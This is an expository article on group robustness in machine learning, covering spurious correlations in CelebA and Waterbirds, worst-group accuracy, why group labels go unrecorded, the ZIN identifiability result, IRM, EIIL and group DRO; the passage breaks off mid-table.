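# Group robustness when the causes of failure are not recorded

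## What is group robustness, and which records does it depend on?

Group robustness is the ability of a machine learning model to do well on every relevant subgroup, not only on average. The field grew out of a common failure in which a classifier scores well on a held-out test set but gets one kind of case wrong most of the time, because it learned to use something that happened to go along with the right answer in the training data. Researchers study this by dividing the data into groups and looking at the lowest group accuracy. Most of their methods for raising it need a record of which group each example belongs to. Benchmark datasets include these records, but ordinary datasets often don't.

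### Hair colour in CelebA

The usual example is CelebA, a collection of photographs of celebrities' faces with yes-or-no annotations, including one for blond hair and one named "Male". The task is to tell from the photograph whether the person is blond. The training set has 162,770 images, and Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, give the breakdown:

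| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Not blond | 71,629 | 66,874 |
| Blond | 22,880 | 1,387 |

Standard training means choosing the model's parameters $\theta$ so that the average loss over the training set is as small as possible. Papers call it empirical risk minimisation, or ERM:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta)$$

Here $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ is its label, and the loss $\ell$ is large when the model gives the right label a low probability. Every image has the same weight, $1/N$, so the 1,387 blond men together have 0.85% of the total weight. A model that misclassified every blond man and no one else would be 99.15% accurate on these images.

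A core feature is a property of the input whose relation to the label holds in every setting of interest. In this task it is hair colour. A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data but not in every setting of interest. Here it is whether the face looks like a man's or a woman's. A model can exploit this feature by predicting that men are not blond, which is right for 98% of the men in the training set. Being a woman is only weak evidence of being blond, because although about 94% of the blond people are women, only 24% of the women are blond.

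The words "of interest" matter in both definitions. Someone who used the classifier only on photographs sampled the way CelebA was, and who cared only about the total number of mistakes, would lose very little by letting it use gender. The feature becomes a problem when the group proportions change, or when errors on blond men matter in their own right. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, traces such correlations to selection bias in data collection, imbalance between groups, and sampling noise.

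A group is the set of all examples that share a label and a value of the spurious feature. CelebA has four, one for each cell of the table. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst:

$$\min_{g}\; \Pr\left[f(x) = y \mid \text{group } g\right]$$

Robustness is measured by the lowest group accuracy, or worst-group accuracy, because the proportions of the groups may change. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) set the problem up as preparation for an unknown future mix of the same groups. Accuracy on any such mix is a weighted average of the group accuracies, so it can't fall below the worst-group accuracy, provided that the kind of images within each group doesn't change.

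The two measures can differ widely on CelebA. In *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, with standard training. Over five runs, its accuracy averaged 95.9% on the whole test set and 40.1% on the worst group. If blond men are about as rare in the test set as in the training set, the errors on them lower average accuracy by roughly half a point.

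Two years earlier, Sagawa and colleagues had found nearly the same result with a larger network, whose accuracy on new images was 94.8% on average but 41.1% for the worst group, blond men. On the training images, its worst-group accuracy was 99.9%. Detecting the failure therefore required group labels on held-out data, because accuracy on the training data was high for every group.

The other standard benchmark is Waterbirds, which Sagawa and colleagues built by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds of water or land. In 95% of its 4,795 training images, the background matches the bird's type, and only 56 images show a waterbird on land.

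These networks are old, but newer ones haven't solved the problem on CelebA by themselves. In *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026) got 39.6% on the worst group from a ResNet-50 with plain fine-tuning. They also froze the features of newer pretrained networks and fitted only a final classification layer in the standard way. This gave 26.3% with a vision transformer pretrained on labelled images and 20.3% with DINOv2, which was pretrained without labels. The same DINOv2 features reached about 84% on the worst group of Waterbirds, so progress on one benchmark is poor evidence of progress on the other.

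### The ideal reference distribution

To say precisely what is wrong with the CelebA training set, one needs something to compare it with. Zhou and colleagues define an ideal distribution for this purpose. Let $\mathcal{Y}$ be the set of labels and $\mathcal{A}$ the set of values that the spurious variables can take. The ideal reference distribution is the mixture that gives every pair of label and spurious value the same weight:

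$$p_{\text{ideal}}(x, y) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|\,|\mathcal{Y}|} \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}} p(x \mid y, a)$$

For hair colour and gender, each of the four groups makes up a quarter of the data. Blond men go from 0.85% to 25%, about 29 times their original share. Half of the men and half of the women are then blond, so gender, the spurious feature, doesn't help predict hair colour on its own. Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023) use the same construction as their test distribution in *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*. A model's accuracy on this distribution equals the unweighted mean of its group accuracies, which they call group-balanced accuracy. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the group accuracies, so it can't be higher than that mean.

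For a single known variable, anyone with group labels can imitate this distribution by resampling. Zhou and colleagues, however, let $\mathcal{A}$ range over all combinations of spurious variables, "both observable and hypothetical", and they say that nobody has access to the resulting distribution in practice. In their example, a classifier for cows and camels would need pictures of both animals on any background, including cows in deserts and camels in green pastures.

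Tsirigotis and colleagues call the general reason the "curse of generative dimensionality". The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of attributes that shape an image. Thirty yes-or-no attributes make more than a billion combinations, so any dataset anyone could collect will contain no images for almost all of them.

A more basic obstacle is that giving the cells equal weight requires knowing what the cells are and which cell each example belongs to. Sagawa and colleagues could balance the backgrounds within each type of bird in the Waterbirds validation and test sets because they pasted the birds onto the backgrounds themselves. They note that they could not produce more examples of the rare groups for their other datasets.

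### Where the group labels go

A group label records which group an example belongs to. Research on group robustness uses these labels in four places, some of which need many more labels than others.

1. Weighting the training data. A developer can sample equally from the four groups, or use group DRO, which trains on the group with the highest current loss. Either way every training image needs a group label, all 162,770 of them in CelebA.
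2. Model selection, which means choosing settings and a stopping point by a score on held-out validation data. If the score is worst-group accuracy, the validation images need group labels (19,867 images in CelebA).
3. Computing the test score. Nobody can report worst-group accuracy without knowing the group of each test image, and CelebA has 19,962 of those.
4. Building a small balanced set for fine-tuning. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, train a network in the standard way and then refit only its last layer on held-out data in which all groups are equally common.

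A small set can be enough for that last use because the core feature is often already in the network. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a standard model on Waterbirds, and its worst-group accuracy was 73.8%. This rose to 93.7% when they showed the model birds on a plain grey background. The model had learned to recognise the birds but gave the background too much weight in the final step, which is much easier to repair than a missing feature.

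In this literature, "without group labels" usually refers to the training data only. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, fit their method's parameters without group labels but tune its settings on a validation set that has them, as they say other methods of this type do. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, a large benchmark of such methods, treat labels in the training set and labels in the validation set as two separate questions. Garg and colleagues give each its own column in their comparison table. They have no column for the test set, since every worst-group figure in the table needed labels there. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, still describes group-labelled validation data as the typical way to decide when such a method should step in during training.

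The 40.1% from 2021 depended on group labels, even though standard training uses none. Zhou and colleagues selected all their models, including that one, by accuracy on the worst validation group. In the experiments where they deliberately gave the training algorithms badly drawn groups, they kept the correct groups for validation and testing. That was a sensible way to isolate the effect of bad training groups, but a developer with no records could neither have selected the model this way nor found out that its score was 40.1%.

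### Two meanings of "unobserved at test time"

Papers often say that the group is unobserved at test time, and the phrase covers two quite different situations.

Sagawa and colleagues train on data that include the group of each example, but they do not assume that the group is available for a new image, "so the model cannot use g directly". The model predicts hair colour from the photograph alone, while the person who scores it has the group of every test image and can calculate worst-group accuracy. This arrangement is normal and often harmless, since hair colour is visible in the picture and a good classifier can predict it without being given the person's gender.

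Withholding the variable doesn't stop the model from learning it. Octadion and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recover the "Male" annotation from the features that their networks computed on CelebA. The classifier scored between 0.96 and 0.999, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

They also describe a case where leaving out the group does real harm. They study prediction sets, where the system returns every label whose score passes a threshold, and they choose the threshold so that the set contains the right label about 90% of the time. With a single threshold for all Waterbirds images, an ordinary model's sets contained the right label for 89% of test images but only 51% of waterbirds on land. Separate thresholds for each group raised the figure for the worst group to 85% without changing the model. To apply them, however, the system has to know or guess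 the background of each new image when it makes a prediction.

In the other situation, the tester lacks the record, so nobody can compute how accurate the model is on blond men. Sagawa and colleagues had a similar problem with MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. They wanted accuracy by group, with the groups depending on whether the second sentence contained a negation word. The official test set was accessible only through online leaderboards, so they could not get accuracy for each group. Instead, they pooled the public data and made their own test set from it. Most people who face this problem cannot solve it that way, because they are missing a fact about each example, and splitting the data differently will not supply it.

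### Why the records are missing

The most common reason group records are missing is cost. Someone has to inspect each example and record the extra attribute, which Qiu and colleagues call prohibitively expensive for a large dataset even when the developer knows what to look for. Labelling only part of the dataset helps, but it is slow when groups are rare. Finding 100 blond men in CelebA would take close to 12,000 annotations if the images were chosen at random, or about 1,750 if the annotator used the hair label to look only at blond people.

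Records may also be missing for privacy reasons. Zhou and colleagues mention demographic facts about users, which a company may be unable to collect or unwilling to share. A guess can sometimes replace the missing record. Zhou and colleagues used a set of 100,000 tweets that annotators had labelled for abuse, with no information about who wrote them. They ran a classifier to estimate the dialect of English in each tweet and formed groups from its output. The resulting worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the worst *estimated* group. Guessing also has legal and moral limits. Octadion and colleagues point out that CelebA's "Male" field is itself a judgement by third parties about photographs, not the person's own account, and that rules on special categories of personal data may forbid such inferences even when they are accurate.

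Some variables go unrecorded because nobody thought of them. Kirichenko and colleagues cite a study in which networks trained to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays relied on metal tokens in the scans that differed from hospital to hospital. A team building such a system would record the diagnosis, and perhaps the patient's age and sex, but would have little reason to record the type of metal token until someone had noticed the problem.

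The hardest case by far is a variable that nobody has thought of. A developer can get around cost by paying for a few hundred labels where they are most useful, and privacy may be handled through consent or an audit by someone who lawfully holds the data. Both remedies require knowing what to ask an annotator or a patient, so spending more on annotation would only improve the records of other variables. Worst-group accuracy is undefined without a list of groups, and here that list is missing. A developer whose model has an average accuracy of 95% and does well on every recorded group may also see no reason to look for others. The developer has only the inputs, their labels and the models trained on them to work with.

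## Can inputs and labels alone show which feature is spurious?

Inputs and labels alone can't, in general, show which feature is spurious. Two processes with different core features can generate the same inputs and labels. A method that uses only inputs and labels must treat the two processes alike, so it will be wrong about at least one of them. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved this in *ZIN* and illustrated it with an example small enough to check by hand.

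### One dataset, two processes

Each example is a picture of a handwritten digit with two features. $X_1$ is the shape, a zero or a one, and $X_2$ is the colour, red or green. The label $Y$ is 0 or 1. The pictures come from two environments of equal size, where an environment is data collected under one set of conditions, such as in a single hospital or year. Nobody recorded which environment each picture came from.

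In process A, shape is the core feature. The label equals the shape with probability 0.75 in both environments. The colour copies the label with probability 0.8 in one environment and 0.9 in the other, an average of 0.85.

In process B, colour is the core feature. The label equals the colour with probability 0.85 in both environments. The shape copies the label with probability 0.8 in one environment and 0.7 in the other, for an average of 0.75.

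For a given label, the shape and the colour match it independently, so the share of each kind of picture is the product of two probabilities. For instance, pictures where both match make up 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.6375 of the pooled data under either process.

| What matches the label | A, env. 1 | A, env. 2 | B, env. 1 | B, env. 2 | Pooled, A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour | 0.600 | 0.675 | 0.680 | 0.595 | 0.6375 |
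| Shape only | 0.150 | 0.075 | 0.120 | 0.105 | 0.1125 |
| Colour only | 0.200 | 0.225 | 0.170 | 0.255 | 0.2125 |
| Neither | 0.050 | 0.025 | 0.030 | 0.045 | 0.0375 |

All four environments differ, but the two processes have the same average in every row. Each row also splits evenly between the two labels, so the last column fully describes the pooled data. More pictures would only improve the estimates of the same four numbers.

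A model that relies on the wrong feature can lose most of its accuracy in a new environment. Suppose the spurious feature matches the label only 10% of the time there. Under either process, a model that follows the colour is right for 85% of the training pictures, and one that follows the shape is right for 75%. In the new environment, the colour model's accuracy stays at 85% if process B generated the data but falls to 10% if process A did. The shape model's accuracy stays at 75% under process A but falls to 10% under process B.

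The strength of a feature's association with the label doesn't show whether the feature is spurious, since colour is the better predictor under both processes. The same problem can occur in real data. *FiLoRA* (2026) measured how much different features reveal about the label in RAVDESS, a set of recordings of actors expressing emotions. Facial expression features, which are mostly core, were about as informative as features of the visual surface, which are mostly spurious.

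### The general result

Lin and colleagues' Theorem 1 extends the example to almost any dataset. Write $X_v$ for the core features, which they take to be the direct causes of the label, and $X_s$ for the spurious ones. Given a distribution $P(X, Y)$ pooled from several environments, there is another process with core features $X'_v$ and spurious features $X'_s$, generating a distribution $P'$, such that

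$$X'_v \neq X_v, \qquad X'_v \cap X_s \neq \emptyset, \qquad P'(X, Y) = P(X, Y)$$

In words, some other process generates exactly the same data, and its core features include at least one that is really spurious. With one feature of each kind, the proof comes down to writing the same joint distribution in two orders:

$$P(X_v)\,P(Y \mid X_v)\,P(X_s \mid X_v, Y) \;=\; P(X_s)\,P(Y \mid X_s)\,P(X_v \mid X_s, Y)$$

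The left side describes a process that draws the core feature, then the label, then the spurious feature. The right side swaps the two features. Both sides equal $P(X_v, X_s, Y)$ by the rules of probability, so the equation holds for every dataset.

The theorem doesn't imply that the swapped process is plausible. Anyone who knows about birds can reject the idea that a photograph's background determines the species, but that knowledge comes from outside the data. The definition of a core feature refers to every setting of interest, but pooled data don't record which setting each example came from.

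### What a record of the environments adds

With such a record, the two processes are easy to tell apart. Under process A, the label matches the shape 75% of the time in both environments, but the colour 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. Under process B, colour is steady and shape varies. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, write the general requirement as

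$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid \Phi(x) = h, e_1] = \mathbb{E}[y \mid \Phi(x) = h, e_2] \quad \text{for all } h, e_1, e_2$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the representation, meaning whatever the model extracts from the input before it predicts. The same value of the representation should imply the same expected label in every environment. A representation that maps every input to one value also meets this requirement, so a training method has to ask for accuracy as well.

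Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, does this by adding a penalty to the loss:

$$\min_\Phi \sum_{e} R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \,\big\lVert \nabla_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \big\rVert$$

Here $R^e$ is the average loss in environment $e$, $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty, and $\bar w$ is a multiplier on the model's outputs that stays at 1. The gradient is nonzero when a different multiplier would lower the loss in that environment. Suppose a model relies on colour under process A and is 85% confident in its predictions. It is overconfident in the environment where colour is right 80% of the time and underconfident in the one where colour is right 90% of the time. Both gradients are then nonzero, and the penalty pushes the model away from colour.

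Lin and colleagues tested this on images. The standard benchmark, CMNIST, follows process A, so shape is the core feature. They also built MCOLOR, which follows process B and swaps the roles of shape and colour. In both test sets, the spurious feature matches the label for 10% of the images. They compared IRM with two methods that don't need recorded environments, EIIL and learning from failure. EIIL, by Creager and colleagues, infers environments from a standard model's behaviour, while learning from failure gives more weight to examples that an early biased model gets wrong.

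| Method | True environments given? | CMNIST test accuracy | MCOLOR test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from failure | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| Standard training on the core feature only | – | 72.1% | 85.0% |

On CMNIST, inferring the environments worked as well as recording them. But on MCOLOR, EIIL, which infers them, fell more than 60 points below standard training. Of the methods given both features, only IRM did well on both datasets, and it was the only one that also used recorded environments.

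### The assumption behind each success

EIIL's good result on CMNIST depends on the standard model having learned the spurious feature. Creager and colleagues state that their proof requires knowing either the spurious feature or a model that extracts it. Colour is the stronger predictor in CMNIST, so a standard model learns colour and the assumption holds. A standard model also learns colour on MCOLOR, but colour is the core feature there, and EIIL trains its final model to ignore it.

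Lin and colleagues' synthetic data show the same dependence more gradually. The core feature matches the label at a constant rate, but the spurious feature's rate changes over time. Lin and colleagues scored each model on four test environments. The table gives accuracy in the worst of the four and is ordered by how far the spurious feature's rate exceeds the core feature's.

| Core feature matches label | Spurious feature matches label (average) | Standard training | EIIL |
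|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 57.3% | 16.8% |
| 90% | 90% | 42.0% | 46.7% |
| 80% | 85% | 25.8% | 49.2% |
| 90% | 95% | 23.4% | 53.8% |
| 80% | 90% | 15.1% | 56.4% |
| 80% | 95% | 7.6% | 59.4% |

EIIL lost 40 points where the core feature was the stronger predictor and gained 52 where the spurious feature led by the widest margin. So it is a good method when the spurious feature dominates the training data, but harmful when the core feature does. The developer has to know which case applies, and by Theorem 1 can't determine this from the inputs and labels alone.

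Other methods make other assumptions. Heterogeneous risk minimisation, for example, assumes that spurious features differ more between clusters of data than core features do. Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023), in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, tried to state the minimum that any such method needs when the inputs are graphs, such as molecules. They begin with a more symmetrical counterexample. The core feature disagrees with the label 20% of the time in both environments, and the spurious feature disagrees 10% of the time in one and 30% in the other. In the pooled data, each feature disagrees with the label 20% of the time, so swapping the two leaves the distribution of the data unchanged.

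To exclude such cases, they assume that the core and spurious features are not equally closely related to the label in any environment. They write that this also resolves Lin and colleagues' counterexample, but it is hard to see how. In all four environments of the digit example, colour is more closely related to the label than shape is, so both processes satisfy the assumption, yet their pooled data are identical. A method would also have to know whether the feature more closely related to the label is the core one.

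### Auxiliary variables

Lin and colleagues' solution is to use an auxiliary variable, which is a recorded fact about an example other than its input and label, such as the time or place of a photograph. The variable doesn't have to record the spurious feature itself, as long as the strength of the spurious correlation varies with it. Splitting the data by the variable then shows that the correlation is unstable.

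Their method, ZIN, has a small network $\rho$ that reads the auxiliary variable $Z$ and assigns each example to one of $K$ environments, usually two. Within each environment, the method compares the loss of a shared classifier $\omega$ with the loss of a classifier $\omega_k$ fitted to that environment alone:

$$\min_{\omega, \Phi}\; \max_{\rho, \{\omega_k\}}\; R(\omega, \Phi) + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left[ R_{\rho^{(k)}}(\omega, \Phi) - R_{\rho^{(k)}}(\omega_k, \Phi) \right]$$

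The term in brackets is large when a classifier trained for one environment would perform better there than the shared classifier, which happens when the representation contains an unstable feature. Training selects the split that makes this term as large as possible and a representation that keeps the term small even under that split.

ZIN finds the core features under two conditions. Let $H(Y \mid \cdot)$ be the entropy of the label $Y$, meaning the uncertainty that remains about $Y$ once the variables after the bar are known.

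- **$Z$ adds nothing about the label once the core features are known.** For every split $\rho$, $H(Y \mid X_v, \rho(Z)) = H(Y \mid X_v)$.
- **$Z$ reveals that each spurious feature is unstable.** For every spurious feature $X_s^k$ there is a split $\rho$ with $H(Y \mid X_s^k) - H(Y \mid X_s^k, \rho(Z)) \geq C$, for some constant $C > 0$.

In process A, the true environment would be a valid $Z$. The shape leaves 0.811 bits of uncertainty about the label whether or not one knows the environment. The colour leaves 0.610 bits without the environment and 0.595 with it. This difference is small, but with enough data it is sufficient to identify colour as spurious.

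Lin and colleagues prove, under some further technical assumptions, that the conditions are both necessary and sufficient. If $Z$ carries extra information about the label, the method discards core features. If no split by $Z$ exposes a spurious feature, the method keeps that feature because it improves accuracy without a penalty.

Because $Z$ must add nothing about the label, nobody can compute a valid split from the inputs and labels alone. A split that uses the label could put every example with $Y = 1$ in one environment and every example with $Y = 0$ in the other. The environment then determines the label, and every feature looks unstable, including the core one.

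Subtler splits also fail. Dividing the digit pictures by whether the colour matches the label makes shape look stable and colour unstable, because the shape matches the label in 0.6375/0.85 = 75% of the pictures in one part and 0.1125/0.15 = 75% in the other. Dividing them by whether the shape matches the label makes colour the stable feature, at 85% in both parts, so which feature appears to be core depends on the split.

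Lin and colleagues tried several choices of $Z$ on synthetic data in which the spurious correlation changed, for example, from south to north but not from west to east. The core feature matched the label 80% of the time, so a model using only that feature had an expected accuracy of at most 80%.

| Variables used to split the data | Accuracy in the worst test environment |
|---|---|
| Both coordinates | 77.3% |
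| The coordinate along which the correlation changes | 77.2% |
| The coordinate along which it doesn't change | 16.8% |
| Inputs | 26.0% |
| Inputs and labels | 58.9% |

Standard training scored 16.6% here, so an uninformative auxiliary variable improved the score very little. Splitting by inputs and labels helped more, and EIIL scored 58.7%. But the spurious feature was the stronger predictor in these data, which is the case that favours EIIL.

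Choosing $Z$ takes some knowledge of how the data arose. Lin and colleagues rule out any variable that is a direct cause or a direct effect of the label. In the chest X-rays with metal tokens that differ between hospitals, the hospital's name would expose the tokens as spurious, but it may be unsuitable as $Z$. If one hospital treats sicker patients, an ambiguous shadow there is more likely to be pneumonia, so the name adds information about the diagnosis even after one has seen the lungs. Checking properly whether a variable adds such information would require already knowing the core features.

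### How well auxiliary variables work on real data

Lin and colleagues tested ZIN on CelebA, where the task was to predict whether the person is smiling rather than their hair colour. They arranged the training data so that most women smile and most men don't. They withheld the gender annotation from ZIN and gave it up to seven others: young, blond hair, eyeglasses, high cheekbones, big nose, bags under the eyes, and chubby.

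| Method | Gender annotation used in training? | Worst test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | No | 47.6% |
| EIIL | No | 50.5% |
| ZIN, one auxiliary variable | No | 47.6% |
| ZIN, four auxiliary variables | No | 63.5% |
| ZIN, seven auxiliary variables | No | 67.3% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 58.1% |
| IRM | Yes | 75.0% |

Using one annotation didn't help, but using seven closed about 70% of the gap between standard training and IRM. This makes sense if no single annotation predicts gender well but several together do. The experiment is good evidence that a combination of other records can replace the missing one. It is weaker evidence that this is practical, because labelling seven facial attributes takes at least as much work as labelling gender. "High cheekbones" is also a doubtful choice, since smiling raises the cheeks and ZIN's conditions exclude annotations that are affected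 by the label.

The land-cover task is closer to a case where the auxiliary variable takes no extra work to obtain. The model classifies land into six types, such as grassland, from satellite measurements over time. Lin and colleagues trained it on places outside Africa and tested it in Africa. Standard training scored 58.3%. ZIN scored 62.5% when it split the data by climate and 66.1% when it split by latitude and longitude.

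Lin and colleagues explain the difference by noting that climate carries information about the land cover itself, as it would if rainfall affects whether grass or forest grows somewhere. A milder version of this objection could apply to location. Giving the climate variables to a standard model as extra inputs lowered its accuracy in Africa to 54.8%, so the gain came from using them to split the data. EIIL reached 64.8% with no auxiliary variable, and Lin and colleagues conjecture that its first model happened to learn the spurious features.

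### Looking for the auxiliary variable inside the input

*Provably Invariant Learning without Domain Information* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) presents TIVA, a method meant to remove the need for a person to choose $Z$. TIVA searches the input for variables that are independent of the label and splits the data by those. A developer can test whether a variable is independent of the label, whereas ZIN's requirement refers to core features that nobody has identified yet.

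If causal effects never cancel out exactly, an assumption called faithfulness, then any effect of the label is correlated with it. A variable independent of the label therefore can't be one of its effects. And a variable that isn't an effect of the label adds no information about it once the label's direct causes are known, which is what ZIN requires.

This doesn't contradict Theorem 1, because it also assumes that faithfulness holds and that the input contains a variable unrelated to the label but related to how the spurious features behave. In the digit example, neither shape nor colour qualifies, since both predict the label.

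On the smiling task, TIVA's results depended on how it searched. Tan and colleagues reached 60.3% worst accuracy with a version that learns a new representation, but 45.7%, below standard training, with one that selects from existing features. On land cover, where the inputs included the location, both versions scored about 68.3%, slightly more than ZIN did with the location picked out by hand.

### When the environments are known but too similar

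If a spurious feature has the same relation to the label in every environment, even a perfect record of the environments does not help distinguish it from a core feature.

*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures the difference between environments with a number $\gamma$, which is zero when the spurious features have the same average, given the core features, in every environment. At $\gamma = 0$, the core features can be impossible to identify even with unlimited data. For one kind of shift in a linear model with normally distributed data, the number of examples needed is proportional to $1/\gamma^2$, so halving $\gamma$ quadruples it. Data from a few very different hospitals may therefore be more useful than data from dozens of similar ones.

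They also construct datasets with only two environments in which an exhaustive search would find the core feature from a feasible number of examples, but no fast algorithm would. This result concerns the worst case and relies on an unproved assumption that a related search problem is hard. Still, it may be one reason for the mixed record of IRM and related methods. Creager and colleagues cite a careful comparison on image tasks in which none of these methods consistently beat standard training.

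Two other recent works specify the assumptions needed. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) requires that leaving out a core feature or adding a spurious one makes the resulting relation unstable, and that spurious features can't exactly make up for a missing core feature. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) shows that two such assumptions are each necessary. If one fails, a set of features that omits some of the label's causes can pass the stability test, and if the other fails, a set that includes the label's effects can pass.

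### Proxies for a hidden group

A separate line of work assumes that a hidden variable $U$, such as a patient's income, affects both the input and the label. These methods adapt a model to one new population, where the hidden groups occur in different proportions, rather than looking for features that are safe in every population. They need unlabelled inputs from the new population.

If the training data recorded $U$, the correction would be simple. In *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies*, Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues (2022) write the best prediction for the new population $q$ in terms of the training population $p$:

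$$q(Y \mid X) \;\propto\; \sum_{i} p(Y \mid X, U = i)\; p(U = i \mid X)\; \frac{q(U = i)}{p(U = i)}$$

The model makes a prediction for each hidden group, weights it by the probability that the example belongs to that group, and adjusts for how much more or less common the group has become. The ratio used for this adjustment can be worked out from the unlabelled inputs.

Without a record of $U$, the method needs two additional variables in the training data. One is a proxy, a noisy indicator of $U$, such as the region where the patient lives. The other is a concept, such as a doctor's summary, through which the input relates to the label within each group. With these variables, the method can recover the groups but not their names, which the formula doesn't need because it sums over all groups. The method assumes that only the group proportions change, that every group in the new population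 also occurs in the training data, and that the input and the proxy each have at least as many categories as there are groups.

A later method, from *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation* (Tsai, Pfohl and colleagues, 2024), makes the prediction without recovering the groups, but it needs the proxy in the new population too. It can use labelled data from several sources instead of the concept, provided there are at least as many sources as groups. If $U$ is continuous, as income is, no finite number of sources is enough in general, although the method still worked in experiments with two.

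Prashant, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders*, require either one proxy or several sources, only one of which has labels. A single proxy isn't enough in general, so they also assume that each hidden group has some inputs that very probably belong to it. If that probability is at least $\eta$, the error in the recovered group probabilities is at most of order $(1-\eta)/(2\eta-1)$. This bound goes to zero as $\eta$ approaches 1 and becomes useless near one half. They argue that $\eta$ approaches 1 when inputs have many informative features, as images do.

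All three also assume that the proxy is related to the input only through $U$. A developer can't test this assumption without seeing $U$, so they have to justify it from knowledge of the subject. It is easier to defend for income and region than for a cause that nobody has thought of.

A proxy may also be too coarse. Rahiminasab, Soumi and colleagues (2026), in *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies*, give the example of an inspector who rates drone manufacturers but can't tell some levels of quality apart. The proxy then separates only classes of hidden values. They show that the best prediction for a new manufacturer can still be identified if the known manufacturers mix these classes in sufficiently different proportions, which requires at least as many manufacturers as classes. The differences in quality that matter for the drones' performance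 must also show up between the classes, and the inspector's ratings can't confirm that directly.

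## Why do remedies weaken when the recorded groups miss the real cause?

The usual remedies for low worst-group accuracy change how much each recorded group counts in training, but not which examples it contains. Suppose a group mixes examples where the spurious feature predicts the right label with examples where it predicts the wrong one. Giving the group more weight then raises the weight of both kinds together, so it does little to reduce the model's reliance on the feature.

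### What group DRO and resampling can change

Group DRO looks for the model whose loss on its worst group is as small as possible:

$$\min_\theta \max_{g} L_g(\theta), \qquad L_g(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(x, y; \theta) \mid \text{group } g\right]$$

To make this easier to optimise, Sagawa and colleagues rewrote it with a weight $\beta_g$ for each of the $m$ groups:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\beta} \sum_{g=1}^{m} \beta_g L_g(\theta), \qquad \beta_g \geq 0, \quad \sum_{g=1}^{m} \beta_g = 1$$

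At each step, the algorithm multiplies a group's weight by $\exp(\eta L_g)$, where $\eta$ is a small step size. It then rescales the weights to sum to 1 and updates the model on the weighted loss. With $\eta = 0.01$, a group whose loss is one unit higher than another's gains about 1% in relative weight per step. Group resampling, a simpler method, draws equally from all groups, which fixes every $\beta_g$ at $1/m$.

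Neither method guarantees success even with the right groups. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that group DRO can reach a low training loss on a rare group and still do badly on new examples from that group.

Whatever the weights are, the model in effect trains on the mixture

$$p_\beta(x, y) = \sum_{g=1}^{m} \beta_g \, p(x, y \mid g)$$

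and only $\beta$ can change. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, describe group DRO in this way, as protection against new mixtures of fixed groups. When the groups are the four combinations of hair colour and gender, one such mixture is the ideal reference distribution, in which every combination is equally common. With other groups, there may be no such mixture.

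### Two groups that no weighting can balance

In a small example from Zhou and colleagues, the label $Y$ and the spurious feature $S$ are each 0 or 1. The training data is split into two groups of equal size, and half of each group has $S = 1$. The table gives the share of each label for each value of $S$.

| | Group 1, S = 0 | Group 1, S = 1 | Group 2, S = 0 | Group 2, S = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
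| Y = 0 | 50% | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Y = 1 | 50% | 100% | 0% | 50% |

Give group 1 the weight $w$ and group 2 the weight $1 - w$. Then

$$P(Y = 1 \mid S = 1) = w \cdot 1 + (1 - w) \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{w}{2}$$

$$P(Y = 1 \mid S = 0) = w \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} + (1 - w) \cdot 0 = \tfrac{w}{2}$$

The difference is one half for every $w$. It would be zero in the ideal reference distribution, so no weighting of these groups can reproduce that distribution.

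$S$ matches $Y$ in 75% of group 1 and 75% of group 2, and therefore in 75% of any mixture of the two. More examples with $S = 1$ and $Y = 0$ would weaken the correlation. These are all in group 2, but increasing that group's share also adds, for each of them, three examples in which $S$ predicts the label correctly.

Changing the weights inside the groups solves the problem. If every example where $S$ and $Y$ differ counts three times as much, and the two groups keep equal weight, all four combinations of $S$ and $Y$ become equally common. But a developer who doesn't know $S$ can't tell which examples to upweight.

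### Mismatched groups on real data

Zhou and colleagues then divided the CelebA training images into two deliberately bad groups:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Men, not blond | 65,487 | 1,387 |
| Women, not blond | 22,880 | 48,749 |
| Men, blond | 0 | 1,387 |
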